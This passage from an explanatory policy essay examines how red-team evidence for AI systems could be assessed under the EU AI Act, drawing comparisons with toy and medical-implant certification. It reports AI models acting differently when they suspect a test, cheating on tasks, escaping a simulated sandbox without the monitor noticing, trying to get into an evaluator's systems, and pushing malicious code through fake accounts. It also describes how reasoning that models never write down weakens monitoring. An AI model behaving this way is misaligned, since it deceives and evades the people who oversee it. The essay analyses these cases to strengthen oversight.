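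Attackers break both assumptions more thoroughly. They look for the weakest point instead of picking inputs at random, learn from each failed attempt, and repeat whatever works. In the hiring example, 3 of 400 attempts succeeded, but that 0.75 percent rate isn't an attacker's chance of success. An applicant who knows one of the three methods might succeed nearly every time, and could share it with thousands of others.

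Good red-teamers also adapt, so a provider learns more about attacks from 400 attempts by a skilled team than from 400 random CVs. But the provider can't calculate a failure rate from those attempts. For attacks, details of the testers' hours, skill and access are more useful than a percentage.

### Would another team get the same result?

The attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed, depends heavily on how the testers count, so two teams can report very different rates for the same system. Suppose an attack works 5 percent of the time. A team that tries it once for each forbidden request will report a success rate of about 5 percent. A second team tries it 50 times for each request and counts the request as a success if any try works. If the tries are independent, that team will report about 92 percent.

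Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares one treatment's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate. They argue that many published comparisons of AI systems have this kind of fault. Success rates are comparable only if the testers validly measured the same thing. The researchers' experiments with 100 harmful requests show that the number of tries and the model's output settings can both change the results.

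Results also vary because judges disagree. Kelly and colleagues had two AI models classify the causes of 1,492 failures, and the two agreed on 84 percent. They agreed less on subtler questions, with one judging 40 percent of the failures to be near misses and the other 32 percent.

Consistency also varies between models with similar ordinary scores. The exam's top five models were right on 96 to 98 percent of single tries, but on average they got all 16 answers in a group right only 85.8 percent of the time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions they always failed and half from questions they sometimes got right. A tester who ran each question once would have missed many of the questions that models only sometimes got right.

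### How it compares with a toy test

The magnet test for toys is a useful comparison, since a laboratory can turn its result into a clear pass or fail:

| | Magnet test | Red-team report on a hiring program |
|---|---|---|
| Would another laboratory get the same result? | Usually | Often not, because testers choose their own attacks and the program's answers vary |
| Who sets the pass mark? | The standard | The provider |
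| Is the specimen the same as the product on sale? | Yes, unless the manufacturer changes production | Only until someone updates the program or the model |
| Is the link to harm known? | Yes, from injuries and basic physics | Sometimes |

Standards committees could narrow some of these gaps. A standard could require at least ten days of work by testers with a certain level of skill, instead of setting a maximum success rate. It could also specify how testers count attempts, and require them to hand over their logs so that another team can reproduce every successful attack. The specimen problem would be harder to solve, because providers have good reasons to update their systems often, including to fix the flaws that red-teamers find.

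The link to harm varies with the threat. The harm is obvious if a manipulated CV pushes a better applicant off the shortlist, but it's much less clear that anyone would suffer if a tester got the same program to write an insulting poem. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) criticises AI testing in general for measuring what models produce rather than what happens to people as a result, and for assessing a system at a single point in time. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that tests before release can't fully anticipate how a system will behave in complex social settings. Both criticisms also apply to toy tests, although some of the properties those tests measure, such as a magnet's strength, are the same whoever buys the toy.

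### When the model suspects a test

Unlike toys, some AI models can detect that they are being tested, or at least that they probably are. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it detects a likely test, a red-team report that finds no problems may describe only the model's behaviour in tests.

UK AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* on 2 December 2026. According to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), in 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem, that the evaluator was reading that text.

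The 96 percent measures suspicion, not how often the model concluded that it was in a test or acted differently as a result. Anthropic's own figure comes closer to measuring that. Its investigators examined the model's internal workings during behavioural audits, and a judge scored each transcript. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of a test seemed to shape a substantive choice in 43 percent of the transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimates whether this made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, a reader can't correct the test results for the effect of awareness.

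Experiments on the effect have given mixed results. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task where cheating was tempting. Telling the model in one added line that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut its cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent. The same line cut its predecessor's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took a couple of days and used one kind of task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

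*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose changed the results substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions having opposite effects.

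These findings may be compatible. The line that peralice added mentioned a test and hinted at its purpose, and the purpose may be what matters. If so, a red team should worry less about whether a model infers that it is being tested and more about whether it can infer what the testers want to see. The error can also go in either direction, so an examiner can't assume that the real system is worse than reported.

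It is hard to tell after a test whether a model behaved well because of its training or because it recognized the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 when testers replayed the July incident, and that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether improved training or evaluation awareness explains the difference.

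The obvious remedy, reading the model's reasoning for signs of suspicion, is becoming less reliable. Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's account of the UK AISI findings. The previous best was problems that would take about 6 minutes. A model that can do that much unwritten reasoning might also suspect a test without writing that down. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind these findings, concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

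Monitoring only a model's actions also has limits. UK AISI told models to break out of a weak simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while another program monitored their actions. When Mythos 5.2 tried, it escaped without triggering an alarm 45 percent of the time, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16 percent of all runs. The test used a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

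A model can also get a good test score by cheating. UK AISI has used a monitor to count cheating attempts in its tests, and treats the counts as minimums because the monitor may miss some. When the institute accidentally set one impossible task, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. Testers therefore have to read the logs behind good results as well as bad ones.

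### How this differs from announced audits

TÜV announced its visits to PIP, and PIP's staff hid the industrial gel before the auditors came. A model that behaves well only in tests would mislead an examiner in a similar way, but perhaps without anyone intending to deceive. For instance, its training may have rewarded good behaviour mainly in situations that resembled tests. The provider may then be as mistaken about the model as the examiner is.

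Some of the remedies for PIP's fraud would therefore work badly here. Questioning employees or threatening them with prosecution won't reveal something they don't know. The model responds to the content of a test rather than its timing, so a surprise visit doesn't help much either, and the tests themselves have to look like ordinary work.

An examiner could compare a model's behaviour in tests with logs of its behaviour in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. This is a better counterpart to comparing purchases with production. But such logs usually exist only after release, and a conformity assessment comes before it. A provider could get some earlier from a trial with a few customers.

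Examiners could also examine the model's internals. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need this access to counter evaluation awareness, including awareness that the model's written reasoning doesn't show. Apollo would benefit from more access, but the UK AISI findings support its argument. The AI Act makes this difficult because notified bodies can get a system's parameters only after exhausting other reasonable means.

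### What the Code of Practice asks of evaluations

The EU's most detailed demands on AI testing are in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which model developers can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission says the code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. The chapter's drafters expected about 5 to 15 companies. The text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers models, not AI systems, so a company that makes a hiring program has no duties under it.

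A developer that signs the Code promises to run lighter tests throughout a model's life and a full risk assessment at least before release. In the full assessment, the developer identifies the risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable, and reduces any that are not. The developer writes and justifies its own criteria for what is acceptable, so the Code has no common pass mark either.

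The Code is more demanding about how developers test. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), they must use state-of-the-art methods to draw out what a model can do. The methods must match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model, which can mean giving it more computing time, better tools or extra training. They must also minimise "model deception" during the evaluation, so the drafters foresaw at least part of the problem of evaluation awareness. The Code doesn't prescribe a method for this, and the findings of 2026 suggest that nobody has a fully reliable one yet.

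Developers also have to bring in qualified outside evaluators. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists exceptions for developers that have already shown the model is as safe as a comparable one, or that can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. Evaluators should get adequate access, such as to the model's internal activity, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. This is considerably more access than the AI Act routinely gives a notified body.

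METR (2025) has turned these requirements into a template for developers. It covers qualified teams, enough resources, and three qualities of a rigorous test: internal validity (the test measures what the testers think it does), external validity (the result holds outside the test), and reproducibility (others can get the same result). These three qualities would be good headings for any red-team report, including one on a hiring program.

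Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that the developer has to send a report on the model's safety to the AI Office before release. The Code also says it is important to share information with companies that build on the model, possibly through agreements, while protecting sensitive information. But this is in its introductory principles, so a small firm can't count on seeing the results.

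### A file for a hiring program

Suppose, though, that the firm behind the hiring program does get a summary of the developer's red-team results. It has added its own instructions, a tool that reads CVs, a scoring formula and a filter. The findings below are hypothetical:

| Developer's finding about the model | Does it carry over? | What the firm still has to test |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in a document can change the model's answers | Yes, as a warning | Whether the same happens with CVs, after the firm's filter |
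| Testers found no way to extract users' data in 200 hours | Only slightly | Whether applicants or recruiters can get at other people's CVs |
| The model often misreads tables in scanned pages | Yes, as a warning | How often this changes the shortlist |
| The model's general answers showed no difference between men and women | No | Whether the program ranks equally qualified men and women differently |
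| The model refuses to help with biological weapons | Hardly relevant | Nothing further for this use |
| The developer added a safeguard against manipulation | Only if the firm's version of the model includes it | Whether it still works with the firm's instructions |

Findings of flaws carry over from the model to the program better than clean results do. If the model has a weakness, the firm should assume that the program has it too until its own tests show otherwise. A clean result depends on the model's exact setup, which the firm has changed. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* and the other critiques of testing before release would probably add that the firm's customers will change it again.

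To test fairness, the firm could take 2,000 CVs from qualified applicants and make two versions of each, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, but otherwise identical. It should submit the two versions separately and mix them with ordinary CVs, so that the model is less likely to detect the test. Suppose the program shortlists 60 applicants only under the man's name and 40 only under the woman's.

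The program may treat even identical CVs differently from one run to the next, so the 100 disagreements alone don't prove bias. The evidence of bias is the 60 to 40 split, but if names made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 6 percent of the time. The result is therefore a reason for concern but not proof. With 8,000 CVs and the same proportions, the split would be 240 to 160, which would be very unlikely to occur by chance. The firm would also need to test less direct signs of sex, such as a career break, because changing the name doesn't test those.

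For manipulation, the file would contain the details from the ten-day exercise, including all three successful attacks. The firm should keep these details after the fix, because deleting them would make the file look better but give an inspector less information. It should also describe the new filter and record what happened when testers attacked it with fresh methods. The firm can honestly conclude that two skilled people failed to beat the new filter in a stated number of days, but not that fewer than 1 percent of attacks will succeed.

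Every result in the file applies to one version of the program and one version of the model. The firm should try to get the developer to keep that version available, or at least to announce changes. After an update, a computer can repeat the CV comparison overnight, but repeating the red-teaming would take another ten days, so the firm should decide in advance which changes would require it.

The firm also has to plan for claims that no test before sale can support, such as that the program finds good employees. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that developers should plan what evidence to collect alongside the claims they may later need to support, because they may not be able to recover the information afterwards. An employer that interviews only the people the program recommends will never learn how good the others were. If it also interviewed a small random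 sample of those the program rejected, it would begin to build the kind of record that joint registries provide for hip replacements.

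## Who would examine red-team evidence, and what could keep them independent?

A provider's red-team report is more convincing if an outsider has checked it, but the AI Act rarely requires this before a system goes on sale. Notified bodies examine only some biometric systems and some AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The firm with the hiring program would judge its own report under internal control, and the first outsider to read it might be an inspector following up a complaint, perhaps years later.

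Government institutes and small private organisations have much of the experience in attacking advanced models. They have no powers under the Act and can examine a model only if its developer lets them.

### Who can demand access?

| Examiner | What it can examine | How it gets access |
|---|---|---|
| Notified body | Some biometric systems and AI in regulated products | Legal powers over providers that apply to it |
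| National market surveillance authority | High-risk systems | Legal powers |
| AI Office | General-purpose models and some systems built on them | Legal powers |
| UK AISI | Advanced models | Agreement with the developer |
| METR, Apollo Research and other private evaluators | Advanced models | Agreement with the developer |

National authorities have the widest powers over high-risk systems. Under the amended Act, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, they get full access to a provider's documentation and to its training and test data where their work requires it. They can also get the source code if their other checks prove insufficient. But they may not have the staff to use these powers. They inspect few machines, and fewer people can interpret a red team's logs than can do a machinery check such as measuring the distance to a light curtain.

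The AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can fine a developer that refuses access. In late 2026 it was still gathering information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU, and what they had changed in response.

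The same newsletter describes an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urging the EU to use its full powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. The signatories also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Their complaint is fair, because the AI Office's legal right to check such claims is of little use without people who can do the checking.

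### Will there be enough notified bodies?

Before a certifier can become a notified body under the AI Act, its country needs a national law and an authority to assess applicants. The Commission lists notified bodies in NANDO, its public database. In May 2026 Team-NB, the association of medical device certifiers, said that designation under the AI Act might begin in early 2027 if legislators acted quickly. It complained that almost two years had passed largely unused.

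The schedule is tightest for biometric systems. The rules for them apply from 2 December 2027, and their providers will need an outside examiner if no cited standards or common specifications exist. A certifier that applied in early 2027 would have less than a year to get designated and assess its first clients. BriefGlance's *EU's AI Watchdog* reports that DEKRA, a German testing company, was the first to get accreditation to audit high-risk biometric AI. A member state still has to designate DEKRA as a notified body.

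Medical device certifiers have until August 2028, and the July 2026 amendments let some of them assess AI before they have full authorisation. Their association, Team-NB, had asked for an easier route in *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), arguing that its members had assessed AI in devices for years. According to RAPS, by October 2025 the association was also warning that overly detailed qualification rules would force certifiers to employ many specialists, and it suggested that officials consider compensating certifiers for rising costs.

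Team-NB's members would benefit from easier designation and from compensation. But the Medical Device Regulation did lead to a shortage of certifiers, so the warning deserves some weight.

In 2025 it expected the main difficulties in assessing AI devices to be administrative and legal, which may be too optimistic. That expectation may hold for software that looks for tumours in scans, which its members know well. It seems less likely to hold for a system built on a general-purpose model that may detect that it is being tested, and certifiers have had little chance to practise assessing such systems.

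### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to in 2026

Private evaluators gained much greater access to the most advanced models in 2026. In February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, for a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Pressure to give outside evaluators more access grew after AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. The paper adds that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo has an interest in the argument because it wants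 to do this kind of work, but the point about timing is hard to dispute. In September, Anthropic and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR's team had started work. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members have company equipment, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. METR publishes its own findings. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can demand redactions in categories fixed beforehand, and it decides what falls into those categories. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, gives customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture as examples.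 METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

For an assessment published in November, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Readers can see what kinds of evidence are missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it.

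METR could still disagree publicly with Anthropic, its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

OpenAI announced four narrower pilots on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

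| Evaluator | What it examines at OpenAI | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards; a test of OpenAI's monitors may follow | METR publishes independently; OpenAI may redact confidential information |
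| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception | One report, with nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Apollo's team of six will be embedded at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo can't publish what an employee says in an interview unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these terms and welcomes the pilots, but concludes that they fall short of Altman's promise.

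Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that Transluce's access isn't comparable to an OpenAI employee's. OpenAI approves the individual evaluators and decides on requests for more access during the six-week pilot. But Transluce may report which requests OpenAI refused and how those refusals affected its conclusions. It can also take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report.

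Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none could read its internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports her criticism and the company's reply that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. Evaluators can also ask to speak to employees whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance.

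These arrangements concern frontier models and how their developers work. They aren't conformity assessments, and they don't give any system a certificate or a CE mark.

### Who pays, and who can end the arrangement?

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November assessment, though it used free tokens to run the company's models. Transluce and its staff take no payment for the OpenAI pilot either, but OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace. Both arrangements avoid the most obvious conflict of interest in CE certification, where manufacturers pay the bodies that assess their products.

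Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its part of the programme looks like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An examiner has a conflict of interest if its client might buy it, even if it charges nothing. OpenAI's protocols do have sections on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

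An unpaid evaluator still depends on the company for access. If METR offended Anthropic, it could lose the work that makes it influential, much as TÜV could have lost PIP's fees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

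The flat no is too strong, because METR has published a conclusion that was awkward for Anthropic. But Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic likens its arrangement to resident bank examiners, but a bank can't tell its examiners to leave. A legal right of access would help embedded evaluators more than a larger budget. Anthropic planned to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support these evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

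### Which safeguards from products would work for AI?

| Safeguard | Does the AI Act provide it? | Do the 2026 agreements? |
|---|---|---|
| An examiner the client doesn't choose | Only for a few systems | No |
| Unannounced re-tests | Authorities may carry them out, but there is no minimum | Partly, where evaluators have continuous access |
| A specimen of the deployed version | Authorities can obtain one | Partly, within the agreed scope |
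| Undisclosed test items | Not required | Some evaluators can run their own tests |
| Raw logs | Yes, though examiners may have to ask | Yes, within the agreed scope |
| A duty to act on warning signs | Partly, for notified bodies | No, but evaluators can publish or escalate |
| Liability | Notified bodies need insurance; compensation depends on national law | Not in the terms Transluce published |

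The pollution audits in Gujarat provide the best evidence for not letting clients choose their examiners. For AI, an authority could draw a qualified notified body by lot and collect the fee through a fund. The body would then have no reason to fear losing the client to a more lenient rival. However, a new examiner would have to learn each system, and a draw would change little in a field with two or three qualified bodies. The Act takes the choice away from clients mainly for biometric systems used by police, immigration and asylum authorities.

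Unannounced re-testing is cheaper for software than for implants, because an examiner can often test a system over the internet. It would catch a provider that switched on a strict filter for the official test and relaxed it afterwards, but it would not address evaluation awareness. Re-testing 50 systems a year, at 20 working days each (two specialists for two weeks), would take 1,000 days of work, or about five full-time specialists. Authorities already have the power to inspect without notice, and the Act lets them do so remotely.

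The examiner also has to know that it is testing what customers use. A provider could record a cryptographic hash of the tested version, a short code computed from its files that changes if the files change. An inspector could later recompute the hash and compare it with the recorded one. If the system runs on the provider's own servers, this doesn't prove which files the servers are using. An inspector could avoid this problem by testing through an ordinary customer's account, and the Act's market surveillance rules allow authorities to obtain samples under a cover identity.

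The hash would have to cover the software around the model as well. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, pointed out in October that better surrounding software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes. A hash takes almost no effort to compute, but each update changes it, so the provider and the examiner would need to agree on which updates require a new test.

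Secret test questions guard against providers that train a system to pass a known test. Suppose an examiner writes 400 questions, publishes a random half and keeps the rest secret. If a system later gets 96 percent of the published questions right but only 84 percent of the secret ones, the gap is 12 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 6 to 18. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, and because the questions were split at random, the secret ones probably weren't much harder. The provider has probably tuned the system to the published half.

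Secret test questions lose their value once they leak, so someone has to keep writing new ones. In medicine, the questions also require patient data that the developer has never seen, and Team-NB named the supply of good independent datasets as one of its two critical data problems. Secrecy also doesn't prevent evaluation awareness, because a model can recognise a new question as a test.

An examiner with raw logs can find bad results that a summary leaves out, as Arconic left out its failed fire test. The Act requires test logs in the technical file, and authorities can also request the logs that a high-risk system records automatically. But a dishonest provider could delete a bad run before anyone asks. An examiner could compare the logs with the provider's computing bills, much as an auditor could have compared PIP's gel purchases with its production. If the file records 400 attempts and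 the provider appears to have paid for enough computing to run 4,000, the examiner could ask it to explain the difference. The extra computing may have gone to ordinary development work, so this check would raise questions more often than it settled them. The main drawbacks are the time it takes to read long logs and the need to protect any personal data in them.

A duty to act on warning signs would stop an examiner from noting a problem and renewing the certificate anyway. Under the Act, a notified body that finds a system no longer complies must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate, unless the provider fixes the problem in time. The Act is less clear about what the body must do when something only looks odd. The *Schmitt* ruling left a similar gap, which gave certifiers a reason to look at less. A standard for AI could avoid this by listing warning signs in advance, such as missing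 logs or a large difference between scores on published and secret questions, and requiring every examiner to check for them. Some would be false alarms, and providers would have to pay for the extra tests.

Liability gives an examiner a financial reason to be careful. The Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless the state assumes the liability, but it gives people harmed by a certified system no claim against the certifier, so they would depend on national law, as the women with PIP implants did. Stricter liability could bankrupt small evaluators, which employ some of the people best at attacking AI models. The interim awards against TÜV in France ran to tens of millions of euros, which few small evaluators could survive. Lawmakers could cap the damages or have the state insure such organisations.

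### The case against more outside examination

There may be too few people to examine red-team evidence. METR's work at Anthropic took roughly 27 person-weeks and addressed mainly one question. A hundred assessments on that scale would occupy about 60 specialists for a year. Most high-risk systems need far less work, and a competent team could probably test a hiring program in a few weeks. But the examiners would compete for staff with AI companies that can pay much more. Solaiman warned that reviewers need expertise suited to the system they review, and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare.

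Companies also worry about trade secrets. Some of what Anthropic asked METR to remove might well have helped competitors. That is a stronger reason to keep evidence from the public than from an authority bound to secrecy. Transluce's full report will go to a committee connected with OpenAI. A similar arrangement could send unredacted reports to the AI Office.

Every outsider who holds sensitive material is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March, and that in May they probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR treated both incidents as near misses and believes the attackers got nothing sensitive. Notified bodies would have a similar problem with patient records in test data, and Team-NB doubts that secure access complying with data protection law will always be practical. Examiners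 can reduce the risk by working on the provider's premises and equipment, as METR and Transluce do, but then the provider controls more of what they can see and do.

Delay is a stronger objection for AI than for implants. Most certifiers of medical devices report needing more than a year to issue a certificate, and an AI provider may have replaced its model several times by then. Even if an examination is quick, its findings may not be published quickly. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. A time-limited delay is sensible for a flaw that attackers could exploit.

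These objections partly support the view that authorities should focus on systems already in use. Joint registries exposed problems with the ASR hip that certification had missed, and the attack on Hugging Face revealed a danger that tests of a finished model would have missed. Authorities that re-test systems on sale can examine the current version without delaying launches.

For a hiring program, this is probably the better use of scarce specialists, provided that authorities re-test without waiting for complaints, because rejected applicants rarely know that a program treated them unfairly. Incident reports also depend largely on what companies notice and disclose. In November the Commission was still asking two of the best-known AI companies how many incidents they had had. Where a single failure could do great or irreversible harm, as with some medical software or the most capable models,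 waiting for the first incident is too dangerous.
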